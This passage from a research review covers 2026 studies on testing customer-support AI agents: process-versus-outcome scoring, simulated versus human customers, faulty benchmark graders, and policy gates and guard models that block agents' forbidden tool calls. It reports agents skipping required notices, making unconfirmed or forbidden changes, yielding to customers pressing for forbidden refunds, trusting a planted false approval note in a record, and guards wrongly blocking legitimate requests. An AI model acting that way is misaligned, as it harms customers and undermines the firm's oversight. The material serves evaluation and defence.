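| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |
| All six | 69.3% | 13.8% |

Banking had the highest success rate when only outcomes were scored, but one of the lowest when process was scored too. Of the 140 banking runs, 132 recorded the right result, and only 8 of those met every requirement. A bank that tested only outcomes would conclude that its agent was nearly ready. In healthcare, agents rarely reached the right outcome at all.

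Scoring process as well as outcome also changes how the models rank. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 tied for the best outcome score at 77.5%, but with process included, GLM-5.1 scored 21.7% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 13.3%. GPT-5.4 reached the right outcome in only 64.2% of runs but came second when process was included, with 20.8%. These rankings are rough, because with 120 runs per model, only six of the 21 pairwise differences were statistically significant.

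### What the CXBENCH figures can support

Stronger models than the seven tested were available in late 2026, and an agent using one might well skip fewer steps. GPT-5.4 was the most capable of the three OpenAI models tested, and none of the seven came from Anthropic or Google. Yu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, only as a second judge.

The closest evidence on stronger models comes from AutomationBench-AA, the private test that replaced τ-Banking in Artificial Analysis' index. Its 657 tasks include customer support work, but the agent operates business software rather than talking to customers. Each task has objectives to complete and conditions the agent must not break. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without breaking a condition in 41.6% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. These results can't be compared directly with CXBENCH's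 13.8%, but they suggest that stronger models also often fail to finish a task while respecting every constraint.

In CXBENCH, the judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 false-passes, so its accuracy matters a great deal. It agreed with a software-engineering expert on 88% of 120 traces. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers had used the same traces to refine the judge's instructions. The check also relied on a single grader and on traces from a single model, GPT-5.4-mini.

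The judge was slightly more lenient than the expert on this sample, passing 33 of the 120 traces on process while the expert passed 27. An overly harsh judge therefore does not explain the low scores, at least for this model. Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra on 720 of the runs barely changed the overall result, from 13.9% to 14.7%, although GLM-5.1's score rose from 21.7% to 28.3%.

A false-pass is not a legal finding. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the researchers had turned the regulations into checks, and some checks come from firms' working procedures rather than from any regulation. Genesys, which sells contact-centre software, part-funded the research and employs one of the researchers. It could benefit from evidence that a language model needs more software around it, but the researchers have released their tasks, grading software and run logs, so others can check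 the results.

### Whether one failed check should fail the whole run

CXBENCH fails a run if the agent breaks any requirement. The judge labels each problem critical, major or minor, but the labels don't affect the score. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each of them 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in 0.85^10, or about 20%, of its runs, which happens to match the share of CXBENCH's outcome successes that also passed on process. An agent can therefore score low even if it meets most requirements.

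One of the insurance runs shows how much the failures can differ in seriousness. A customer wanted the insurer to review whether her damaged car was a total loss. GPT-5.4-mini read the policy summary, drafted the request, gave the required notices, corrected a mistake in the draft, got her confirmation and filed the right request. The graders found three faults: the agent never checked whether the caller had the authority to report the claim, did not look at the existing claim before starting, and gave its notices with the first draft without properly carrying them over to the corrected one. The first fault could let a stranger interfere with someone's claim, while the third would probably make no difference to a customer who had heard the notices a minute earlier.

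The timing of the Regulation E notice raises a similar problem. An agent fails the check if it mentions the letter just after the customer confirms the draft, even though the customer leaves the conversation knowing what to do. Yu and colleagues say they chose this checkpoint themselves because they could observe it in the trace.

The study also tested whether any single fixed rule was responsible for the low scores. The biggest effect came from an insurance rule that the agent must read the policy summary before checking the caller's authority. This rule comes from a firm's workflow, not the law, and agents broke it in 47 of the false-passes. Removing it raised one model, Qwen3.6-plus, from 18 to 24 successful runs out of 120. Almost none of the other removals changed a result. One badly chosen fixed rule therefore doesn't explain the low scores, but a large number of minor items on the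 judge's checklists still could.

Still, requiring every step for a pass is the right standard for judging whether a customer got everything she was owed, provided she was actually owed every step on the list. A bank that gives the right deadline, amount and reference number has not met its legal duties if it leaves out an address it was required to give.

The 13.8% therefore probably exaggerates how often customers would be harmed, but it shows that agents with good outcome scores routinely skip steps. A bank running such a test should count failures separately for each requirement and have its compliance lawyers decide which ones matter. If the agent leaves out the address in 30% of calls and reads records in an unusual order in another 30%, only the first problem is urgent.

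### Giving the agent one step at a time

Agents may skip steps partly because they have to keep track of a whole procedure. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested this with JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. They wrote each procedure as a flow chart in which every box is a task and every arrow has a condition. In the loan procedure, for example, the agent may decide only after verifying the customer's identity and assessing credit, finances and risk.

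The scoring is strict here too. A conversation gets zero if the agent misses a tool call, adds one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise its score is the share of details, such as account numbers, that the agent entered correctly. This catches a lender's agent that approves a loan without the risk assessment, but not one that leaves out a required notice, because the scoring ignores what the agent says.

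Balaji and colleagues compared two ways of giving the agent the procedure. In the first, the agent received the entire flow chart as written instructions, along with all the tools. In the second, it received only the current step and the tools for that step, and separate software chose the next step from the results. GPT-4o's average score was 0.56 with the first method and 0.72 with the second. The smaller and cheaper GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.44 to 0.65, so with the second method it scored higher than GPT-4o did with the full flow chart.

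GPT-4o improved only in conversations where something went wrong. When the customer had all her information and every tool worked, it scored 0.87 whether it was given the full instructions or one step at a time. When a tool failed, giving it one step at a time raised its score from 0.51 to 0.86. When the customer lacked a required detail, the score rose from 0.31 to 0.53. Agents with the full instructions tended to continue despite the problem, which the step-by-step software prevented.

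Some errors remained under both methods. Agents sometimes copied an example value from a tool's description instead of using the customer's answer, recording a credit score of 720 as 700, for example. That error could change the decision on a loan application.

All the models Balaji and colleagues tested are old, and newer ones may handle long instructions better. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which already uses the step-by-step method on more than 6,000 calls a day for its clients. That shows the method is practical at scale, but not how often it makes mistakes. The method also depends on someone drawing the flow chart correctly. Of ten charts that a language model drafted for the benchmark, only four satisfied all five contact-centre workers who reviewed them.

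### When the customer speaks instead of typing

The tests so far use typed text, but many customers phone. Balaji and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend a text agent to voice by adding software that turns speech into text and reads the agent's replies aloud. A newer kind of voice agent processes sound directly and can listen while it talks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, on 278 shop, airline and phone-company tasks from τ²-bench.

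The simulated caller is a language model with a synthetic voice. The software adds hesitations, coughs, background noise, phone-line sound quality and short gaps in the connection. The caller can interrupt, murmur "mm-hmm" or speak to someone else in the room. As in the text version, success depends largely on the state of the database at the end of the conversation.

A text agent using GPT-5 succeeded in 85% of these tasks. With clear American speech and no noise, the voice agents succeeded in 31% to 51%. Under realistic conditions, with noise, varied accents and interruptions, they succeeded in 26% to 38%. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent rather than the simulated caller.

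Many of the difficulties start with names, email addresses and order numbers. If the agent mishears a surname, the identity check fails and the call may get no further. The researchers told the agents to ask callers to spell these details letter by letter, but an agent can also mishear the letters or put them together wrongly.

Accents lowered success rates the most overall, but the effect depended heavily on the supplier. The success rate of xAI's agent was 38% lower with accented speech than with clear speech, while Google's was almost unchanged. A bank could therefore make its service much less equal for callers with different accents just by changing suppliers, and an average score from callers with one accent would not reveal this.

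No agent was good at both the task and the conversation. xAI's had the highest success rate but interrupted callers the most. OpenAI's replied fastest and nearly always answered when it should, but it hardly ever ignored sounds not meant for it. That could matter when an agent needs the caller's confirmation to file a dispute. If the caller says "yes, in a minute" to her child, the agent might take it as permission.

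These voice models date from December 2025 to February 2026. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a larger voice benchmark from August with 3,825 scored conversations, describes current voice agents as far more capable than those in Ray and colleagues' test. The 26% to 38% is therefore out of date as a measure of current voice agents. A firm that wants to use a voice agent on its phone lines should test it on the same tasks by text and by voice, with callers whose accents match those of its customers, because a good score in typed conversations is weak evidence that the agent will work well on the phone.

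## Whether simulated customers predict real ones

A good score with simulated customers shows that an agent can deal with a language model playing a customer. Two research teams have tested how well such scores predict performance with people. Both took tasks from τ-bench, kept the agent the same, and replaced the simulated customer with human participants.

### The same tasks with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 shop and airline tasks. Three people attempted each task. Thirty-one language models also played the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

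The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, and succeeded in 77.8% of conversations with the easiest one. A firm that had tested with that model would have expected about 22% of conversations to fail, but 36% of those with people did.

The simulated customers were more polite than the human participants and told the agent more. GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In 29% of their messages, people wrote three words or fewer, which GPT-4o almost never did. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. GPT-4o gave its name and postcode in a full sentence, said it had no order number, and finished in three turns. The human participant typed only a name and postcode, ran into an identity-check error, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed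 eight turns.

They also reacted differently when the agent went wrong. In an airline task, the participant rejected the agent's choice of booking and repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologised for the confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway. Overall, GPT-4o changed its request or suggested another approach in 19% of its messages, and people did so in 8%. A bank relies on the customer to notice when the agent has drafted a dispute over the wrong payment, so a simulated customer who goes along with mistakes is a poor test of that safeguard. (The researchers counted these reactions by matching words and phrases, so the rates are approximate.)

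After each conversation, participants and models rated the agent. GPT-5.1, the model the researchers examined most closely, gave higher ratings than people did, by 18% of the scale for overall performance and 55% for how human the agent seemed. People also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Either judgment can be wrong, because customers can't see the database and some of the answer keys contain errors.

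Using a more capable model to play the customer did not reliably help. Prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration lowered its overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The prompt made it less polite, as intended, but also far more hesitant than people are. The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between people and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

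The participants were an imperfect stand-in for real customers too. Someone playing a part can forget what to ask for, which is less likely when the missing money is her own. The researchers also discarded conversations in which a participant had not followed the instructions well enough, whereas a bank has to serve confused callers. Forgetting would tend to lower the measured success rate and discarding would tend to raise it, so 63.6% is not an estimate of success with real customers either.

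### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the error in simulated scores varies. A firm therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points.

They first varied only the model that played the customer in τ-bench's 115 shop tasks. The GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A supplier could therefore advertise a gain of nearly nine percentage points without changing its agent.

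The comparison with people used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had always completed. Across the six levels, the agent succeeded half the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. These averages are close because large errors at individual levels partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 31% of the time with people and never with simulated customers. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. The average gap per level was 15 percentage points.

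Part of the gap on the hardest tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a true success rate of 20% produces five failures in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks landed in the hardest group by bad luck. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, although that figure is based on only three tasks.

Simulated tests also pointed to different causes of failure. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of those with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually the one who misunderstood something or carried out only part of the task. A support agent has to cope with these mistakes, but a firm that fixes only the failures it sees in simulation will spend little effort on them.

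### What this means for equal service

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants from several groups, including speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Participants typed their messages, so accents had no effect.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
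| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 points |

The differences between countries were small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two American groups was too large for that. Across all ages, the agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of AAVE, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the gap was 19 points, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. With AAVE speakers, the agent was especially likely to take the right action with the wrong details, which at a bank could mean disputing the wrong amount.

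The study can't show that dialect alone caused the gap. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were white, so the groups may have differed in ways other than dialect. The cause affects which remedy a bank should choose, but customers who get worse service need a remedy whatever the cause.

A test with one kind of simulated customer cannot reveal such a gap, and asking the model to play different kinds of people does not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers gave simulated customers a typical Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the results moved about eight points closer to those of Indian participants. Doing the same for Kenya moved the results nearly nine points further from those of Kenyan participants. A prompt that limited politeness improved the match for AAVE speakers but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English.

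Evidence that an agent serves different groups equally well therefore has to come from real people in those groups. When success rates are near 50%, a firm needs roughly 300 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap, and about 1,600 to detect a 5-point gap.

### When the test is wrong

Both studies used τ-bench tasks that were later found to contain mistakes. People and simulated customers faced the same mistakes, so comparisons between them are still informative, but the absolute scores are less so.

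Some of the 24 airline tasks that Princeton left out of its "clean" test had the wrong passenger details in the answer key. In others, the key required a cancellation that the airline's policy prohibited. This second kind of error can raise or lower a score, because an agent that follows the policy fails and one that breaks it may pass.

The successor test, τ²-bench, has similar faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two flight bookings and asks what her other flights cost in total. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and tells her $708. The answer key lists $1,628, because it includes the bookings she has just cancelled, so the agent fails.

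In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much such faults matter. They judged 25 of the 50 airline tasks to be faulty: nine had keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 agents, the average chance of succeeding five times out of five was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% on the other 25 tasks, which implies that the agents almost never did so on the faulty ones.

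That audit could find only errors that make agents look worse, because it looked for faulty tasks by starting only from failed runs. Attempts to identify the faulty tasks have also produced different lists. An earlier audit by Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on this audit's list. Two language models given the same job flagged 33 and 35.

Errors that make agents look better are harder to notice because nobody complains when an agent passes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) looked for such errors by giving deliberately bad answers to the grading software of several tests. One task asked an agent to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether the budget covered it. The grader gave full marks to replies with the right total even if they were wrong about whether the budget was sufficient. Another task allowed at most an hour between appointments,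 but the grader accepted gaps of up to 24 hours. Scores can also rise because an agent has seen the answers. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton's page for the original test, removed the results of one agent whose built-in examples included tasks from the test.

Grading software can err just as badly by marking correct work wrong. Xiao and Cai found a tax test whose grader deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Fixing this raised the scores of three models by more than 80 percentage points without any change to their answers. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports that a test of data-engineering agents also failed correct work, partly because of vague column descriptions and wrong reference values.

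A firm that writes its own test will make mistakes of this kind, but it can find many of them with little effort. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test for ticket-machine assistants, had an outsider check the expected outcomes of 50 cases against the fare rules and network map. The outsider confirmed 49 and found a fare calculated for two adults instead of one. A bank could ask a compliance officer to do the same. The bank should also read the traces of tasks that every agent fails, and test the grader with answers it should reject.

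### Why simulation is still useful

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to test 29 combinations of model and settings for one support agent. No bank could responsibly try that many untested agents on its customers. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took under ten minutes.

A simulator can also get the success rate wrong and still show correctly which of two agents is better. If it overstates both success rates by ten points, the difference between them is unaffected. The comparison is reliable only if the agents don't differ in what the simulator gets wrong. For example, if a new version asks fewer questions before it acts, simulated customers who volunteer everything at the start will make it look faster and no less accurate, but it will do the wrong thing for real customers who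 say only "it's about my card."

Simulated customers predict the direction of a difference more reliably than its size. *UserArena* (2026) compared simulators with a real experiment in which an online shop tested two ways of ranking products. The best simulator, a specialised one, reproduced 71% of the real effect on how often shoppers clicked, and the other specialised simulators reproduced between 2% and 30%. Two recent general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, overestimated the effect. Clicking on products is very different from disputing a payment, but the result suggests that stronger models alone have not solved the problem.

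Simulation is most convincing when it finds a fault. If an agent credits a simulated customer's account without checking her story, the firm knows the agent can do this, however unrealistic the customer was. Finding no fault is convincing only if the simulated customers tried to provoke one. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores for succeeding in all five of five attempts.

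Zhou, Sun and colleagues defend simulation as a first step. They recommend using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order.

### Checking a simulator against a firm's own customers

The most direct check is to predict the agent's live error rate from the simulated test and compare the prediction with the actual rate. No published study appears to have done this for a support agent using human-confirmed errors, though Nubank has come closest.

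Alcobaça and colleagues studied four versions of an agent, each of which had answered real customers' questions about card deliveries. They compared 1,000 live conversations with 250 simulated ones for each version. An LLM judge applied the same five checks to both, such as whether the agent had looked up the delivery data.

| Version | Checks failed, live | Checks failed, simulated |
|---|---|---|
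| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because four of the 24 possible orderings would have matched the live ranking at least as well. Its failure rates were off by as much as 12 points, again in both directions. The simulator's design made a large difference. Nubank's came from a specialist supplier, Guardrails AI, while a simpler one, which just prompted a recent OpenAI model to act as a customer, ranked the best version last.

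The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. An LLM judge identified the failures, and one of the five checks was whether replies were concise, so the percentages don't measure harm to customers. Two of the study's authors work for Guardrails AI.

Nubank then tested two agents that had done well in simulation with real customers, and both increased the share of customers who finished without asking for a human. It did not report live tests of agents that had done badly in simulation, so we can't tell how many good agents the simulator rejected. In an earlier Nubank paper, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), versions with fewer failures in offline tests also tended to have more satisfied customers. Those tests used real conversations, simulated ones or both, so we can't separate out the simulator's contribution.

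A firm could do a stricter version of this check with little extra work. Before launch, it would write down a prediction for each requirement, for example that the agent will leave out the notice about written confirmation in 3% of dispute calls. After launch, trained staff who haven't seen the predictions would grade a random sample of live conversations. Twenty requirements would give twenty comparisons for a single version of the agent, which is more informative than one overall score for each of four versions. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) distinguishes three problems that could explain a wrong prediction. The grader may be measuring the wrong thing, which adjusting the final score cannot fix. It may also miss differences between agents, or the test cases may not resemble live ones.

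Before launch, a firm can replay past contacts from customers who agreed to this use. For each contact, it restores the customer's records to their state that day, starts with her real first message, and gives the simulator her goal, the facts of her case and her writing style. The replay can't follow the original word for word, because the new agent may ask something the old one didn't, and the simulator then has to invent an answer. Replays also leave out customers who refused consent and those who gave up before explaining their problem.

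Scoring a simulator by how closely its messages resemble those of real customers can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, for instance by telling it to approve broken work. Measures adapted from four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten faults, and those from the 451-person study detected none. The tasks involved making things such as web apps and designs, so the measures may work better in customer service. A firm can test its own checks by planting faults in its simulator in the same way.

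Paid human testers can fill some of the gaps left by replays and models. They should include people who find the service hard to use, such as customers in debt, people with disabilities, and people with limited English, and some should bring a problem they have really had instead of a scripted one. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so testers would need about 50 hours for 300 conversations. However, testers know that their own money is safe, and a firm shouldn't frighten people to make a test more realistic. It will therefore learn little from any test about callers who are afraid or in crisis, and it is safer to send them to a human worker from the start.

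## Experiments on limiting what the agent may do

A firm can also limit what an agent may do, however well the agent performs in tests. In 2026, several research teams built software that enforces such limits, then measured how many forbidden actions it let through and how much legitimate work it blocked.

### How a gate decides

A gate is a program that sits between the agent and the software that carries out its tool calls. It reads each proposed call, looks up the facts it needs in the firm's records and applies its rules. It then passes the call on, or blocks it and notifies the agent.

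A gate needs trustworthy facts to work reliably. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that uses the firm's database and a log of the agent's earlier calls. It doesn't accept claims in the conversation or text returned by a tool as evidence. If someone adds a false note to an order record saying that the customer has approved a payment, the agent may treat the note as true, but the gate checks for a separate record of the approval and finds none.

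Firms can combine several kinds of limit, and each leaves something open.

| Limit | Example of a rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read or write access | The agent can look up a bill but not change it | It misreports the bill |
| Amount ceiling | No refund above $50 | It grants many small wrongful refunds |
| Identity and ownership | The order must belong to the customer who passed the identity check | A stranger passes the check |
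| Order of steps | The agent must look up an order before changing it | It looks but ignores the result |
| Fresh confirmation | The customer must have approved this exact change within the last ten minutes | She misunderstood what she approved |
| Human approval | A human worker must approve any change of address | The worker approves without reading |

Confirmation needs the most care. LEANGUARD ties each approval to one action, its details and the state of the records at that moment, and the approval works only once. A customer who approves a $40 payment has therefore not approved a $400 payment or a second $40 payment. Human approval is similarly limited, since it shows only that a second person accepted the action, which may still be wrong.

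### One refund through the gate

Suppose a phone company's customer returns a $40 charger and asks for a refund to a different card from the one she paid with. The agent proposes the refund. The rules in this example resemble those Sankar and colleagues wrote for shop returns, with a ceiling and a fraud rule added.

The gate first checks for a permit, a rule that puts a type of action on the agent's list, and refuses the call if there isn't one. Refunds are on the list, so the gate then checks the requirements, all of which must hold. The customer must have passed the identity check, the order must be hers, and the agent must have looked up the order's status. The company must have delivered the charger. The refund must be no more than $50 and go to the original card or a gift card, and the customer must have confirmed it.

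Every requirement is met here except the one about the card. The gate blocks the call and returns the failed requirement to the agent. The agent explains this to the customer, who accepts a refund to the original card. Because the details have changed, she has to confirm again before the agent can propose the new refund.

The gate also checks prohibitions, which block an action even if everything else is in order. The company might prohibit automatic refunds on accounts under investigation for fraud. If the fraud system is down, a careless rule would find no warning on the account and conclude that there is no investigation. LEANGUARD treats missing data as an error, and any error leads to a refusal. The full condition is:

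allow = at least one permit applies, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies, and no rule met missing or faulty data

When the gate allows the refund, it records the refund as under way before sending it to the payment system. If the payment system doesn't respond, the agent can't try again and risk paying the customer twice.

Having the agent refuse when data are missing protects the company, but the customer is still owed $40 and now needs a human worker. Software faults can also trigger these refusals, and in the researchers' tests a fault in how the software handled prices caused 72 of them.

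Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and proved that the gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. The proof rules out bugs in the decision step, but it does not show that the rules are right, that the records are accurate, or that every action passes through the gate.

### Small and large models behind a gate

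Sankar and colleagues published their results in November 2026. They wrote 45 rules for the shop, airline and phone-company tasks in τ²-bench and tested five small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 278 tasks, with and without the gate.

Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 tool calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Seventeen of these calls broke a rule about the order of steps. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether the customer had agreed to each change. In the runs with the gate, it stopped 338 calls to make changes that the customer had not confirmed.

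With the gate, the agents carried out no forbidden calls. The design guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. The task completion rates are more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% when it blocked calls without giving a reason. When it also identified the broken rule, they completed 70.9%, which is 1.8 percentage points below the rate without the gate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

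The loss was larger than average on shop tasks, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even when the gate gave reasons. One shop rule allowed only one modification per order, which was stricter than the shop's own policy. This rule stopped 158 calls, so it may explain part of the loss.

The gate blocked 1,702 calls, but nearly a third would have failed without it. These were attempts by phone-company agents to use tools on the customer's own phone. The number of blocked calls is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a gate prevents.

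Giving agents reasons for refusals raised the share of refused actions that they later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Sankar and colleagues also tested whether software could correct refused actions without the model. It found an acceptable version for 88 of the 252 actions refused because of wrong details, and 64 of those versions would have sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, and a customer would still have to confirm the corrected refund.

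Stronger models may make fewer forbidden calls, but they can also benefit more when a gate refuses one. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a gate called FORGE with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model tried each of 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks four times.

| Tasks and measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
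|---|---|---|
| Airline, single try | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, all four tries | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Shop, single try | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Shop, all four tries | 71.9% | 74.6% |

A gate can raise success because a forbidden change usually leaves the records in the wrong state and fails the task, while a refusal gives the agent another chance. Nearly all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of model and task in which the gate refused at least one call. Single-try success on those rose by 31 percentage points. The gain also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% on airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

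FORGE typically took less than a millisecond per decision. Conversations with it took less than 7% longer on average and cost less than 4% more, partly because agents had to try again after a refusal.

Some of FORGE's airline rules use the text of the conversation, for example to determine why a customer wants to cancel. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) object in *POLICYGUARD* that an earlier version of these rules searched for words from hand-picked lists, which can miss customers who use other words. Palumbo and colleagues used simulated customers, who tend to state their reasons more fully than real ones, so rules of this kind may work less well in live service.

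### Asking a second model

In Kang and colleagues' system, PolicyGuard, a second language model checks the whole conversation against the written policy and a checklist before the agent changes anything. It then either allows the change or blocks it and sends the agent a message listing what is missing, such as an offer of travel insurance.

They argue that the tool call alone often doesn't contain enough information to decide whether to allow it. An agent can write an identical booking call whether or not the customer has said yes, so a rule that checks only the call will be wrong in one of those cases. By their count, 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups.

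One experiment compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, an existing system that turns a policy into fixed code that checks the details of each tool call. With PolicyGuard, the share of airline tasks completed in all four tries rose by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ToolGuard raised it by 6 points for GPT-5.4 but lowered it by 14 for Claude and 4 for Gemini.

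ToolGuard made more errors than PolicyGuard, both in allowing changes it should have blocked and in blocking changes it should have allowed. In tasks where the agent should have turned the customer down, ToolGuard let through 15 of 34 attempted changes, and PolicyGuard let through 2 of 37. A few of these changes may have been legitimate, because the researchers labelled each call by its task. With no guard, Claude succeeded in all four tries on 50% of the tasks that required a change, compared with 19% with ToolGuard and 58% with PolicyGuard. Outside the airline tasks, PolicyGuard's benefit was only about one percentage point.

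These results count against rules that check only the call. LEANGUARD and FORGE also keep a history of earlier steps. A fixed rule can check for confirmation if the customer gives it in a form that software can record, such as pressing a button in the bank's app, but inferring consent from a chat requires a model's judgment. In the LEANGUARD tests, a separate model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded approval wrongly. In one case it dropped a limit the customer had set on the payment.

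A second model also takes time. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built their own PolicyGuard-style check and compared it with fixed rules on airline tasks. Conversations averaged 37 seconds with the second model and 21 with the rules. Task success did not differ significantly.

A firm can also train a model specifically to check an agent's tool calls. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small Qwen model on examples of calls that policies allowed or forbade. The policies included caps on transfers, access only to one's own records, and approval by two people. In the main test, half of the 1,070 cases contained a forbidden call. Each forbidden call used a tool the agent was allowed to use, so the guard had to check the details of the call.

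| Guard | Forbidden cases wrongly allowed | Legitimate cases wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the agent (Claude Sonnet 5) knows the policy | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B (unrelated to Kang and colleagues' system) | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

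Training more than halved the number of forbidden cases that the guard let through but doubled the number of legitimate ones it blocked. Which error matters more depends on how often customers ask for something forbidden. If 1% of 10,000 requests at a bank broke a rule, a guard with the error rates in the last row would stop 92 of the 100 forbidden requests and miss 8. It would also block about 740 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so nearly nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. The bank would need enough staff to handle these wrongly blocked requests.

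The trained guard did worse on unfamiliar records from another benchmark, where it blocked at least one call in 12 of 18 runs that broke no rule. Those runs averaged about 15 calls each, which gave it many chances to raise a false alarm.

Shang and colleagues did not compare their guard with a complete set of fixed rules, and they accept that a firm can use such rules directly where it has them. Software can enforce a $500 ceiling by comparing two numbers, so there is no good reason to use a model that lets 8% of forbidden cases through. A second model is more useful for requirements that depend on meaning, such as whether the customer really agreed. A firm can combine it with fixed rules, which would still limit the damage when the model is wrong.

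### Turning a written policy into rules

Writing the fixed rules takes work because a bank's policies are long. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft LEANGUARD's rules and then corrected them by hand. Yu, Kim and Choi, of the company Corners, automated more of this work in NOMOS. A language model drafts rules from each clause of the policy, and ordinary software checks the drafts for faults before the gate uses them.

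The software found structural faults in 37% of 79 draft rules for the airline and 13% of 53 for the shop. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools it needed for authentication, so the agent could never have used any of them. An airline draft would have required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status. When the researchers switched off all the checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

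A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. The phone company's policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule against requesting payment for overdue bills, the only bills for which the agent should request it. Yu, Kim and Choi caught the error when they replayed old conversations and found that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in those that had ended successfully. A firm can run the same check on its own records before turning on a new rule.

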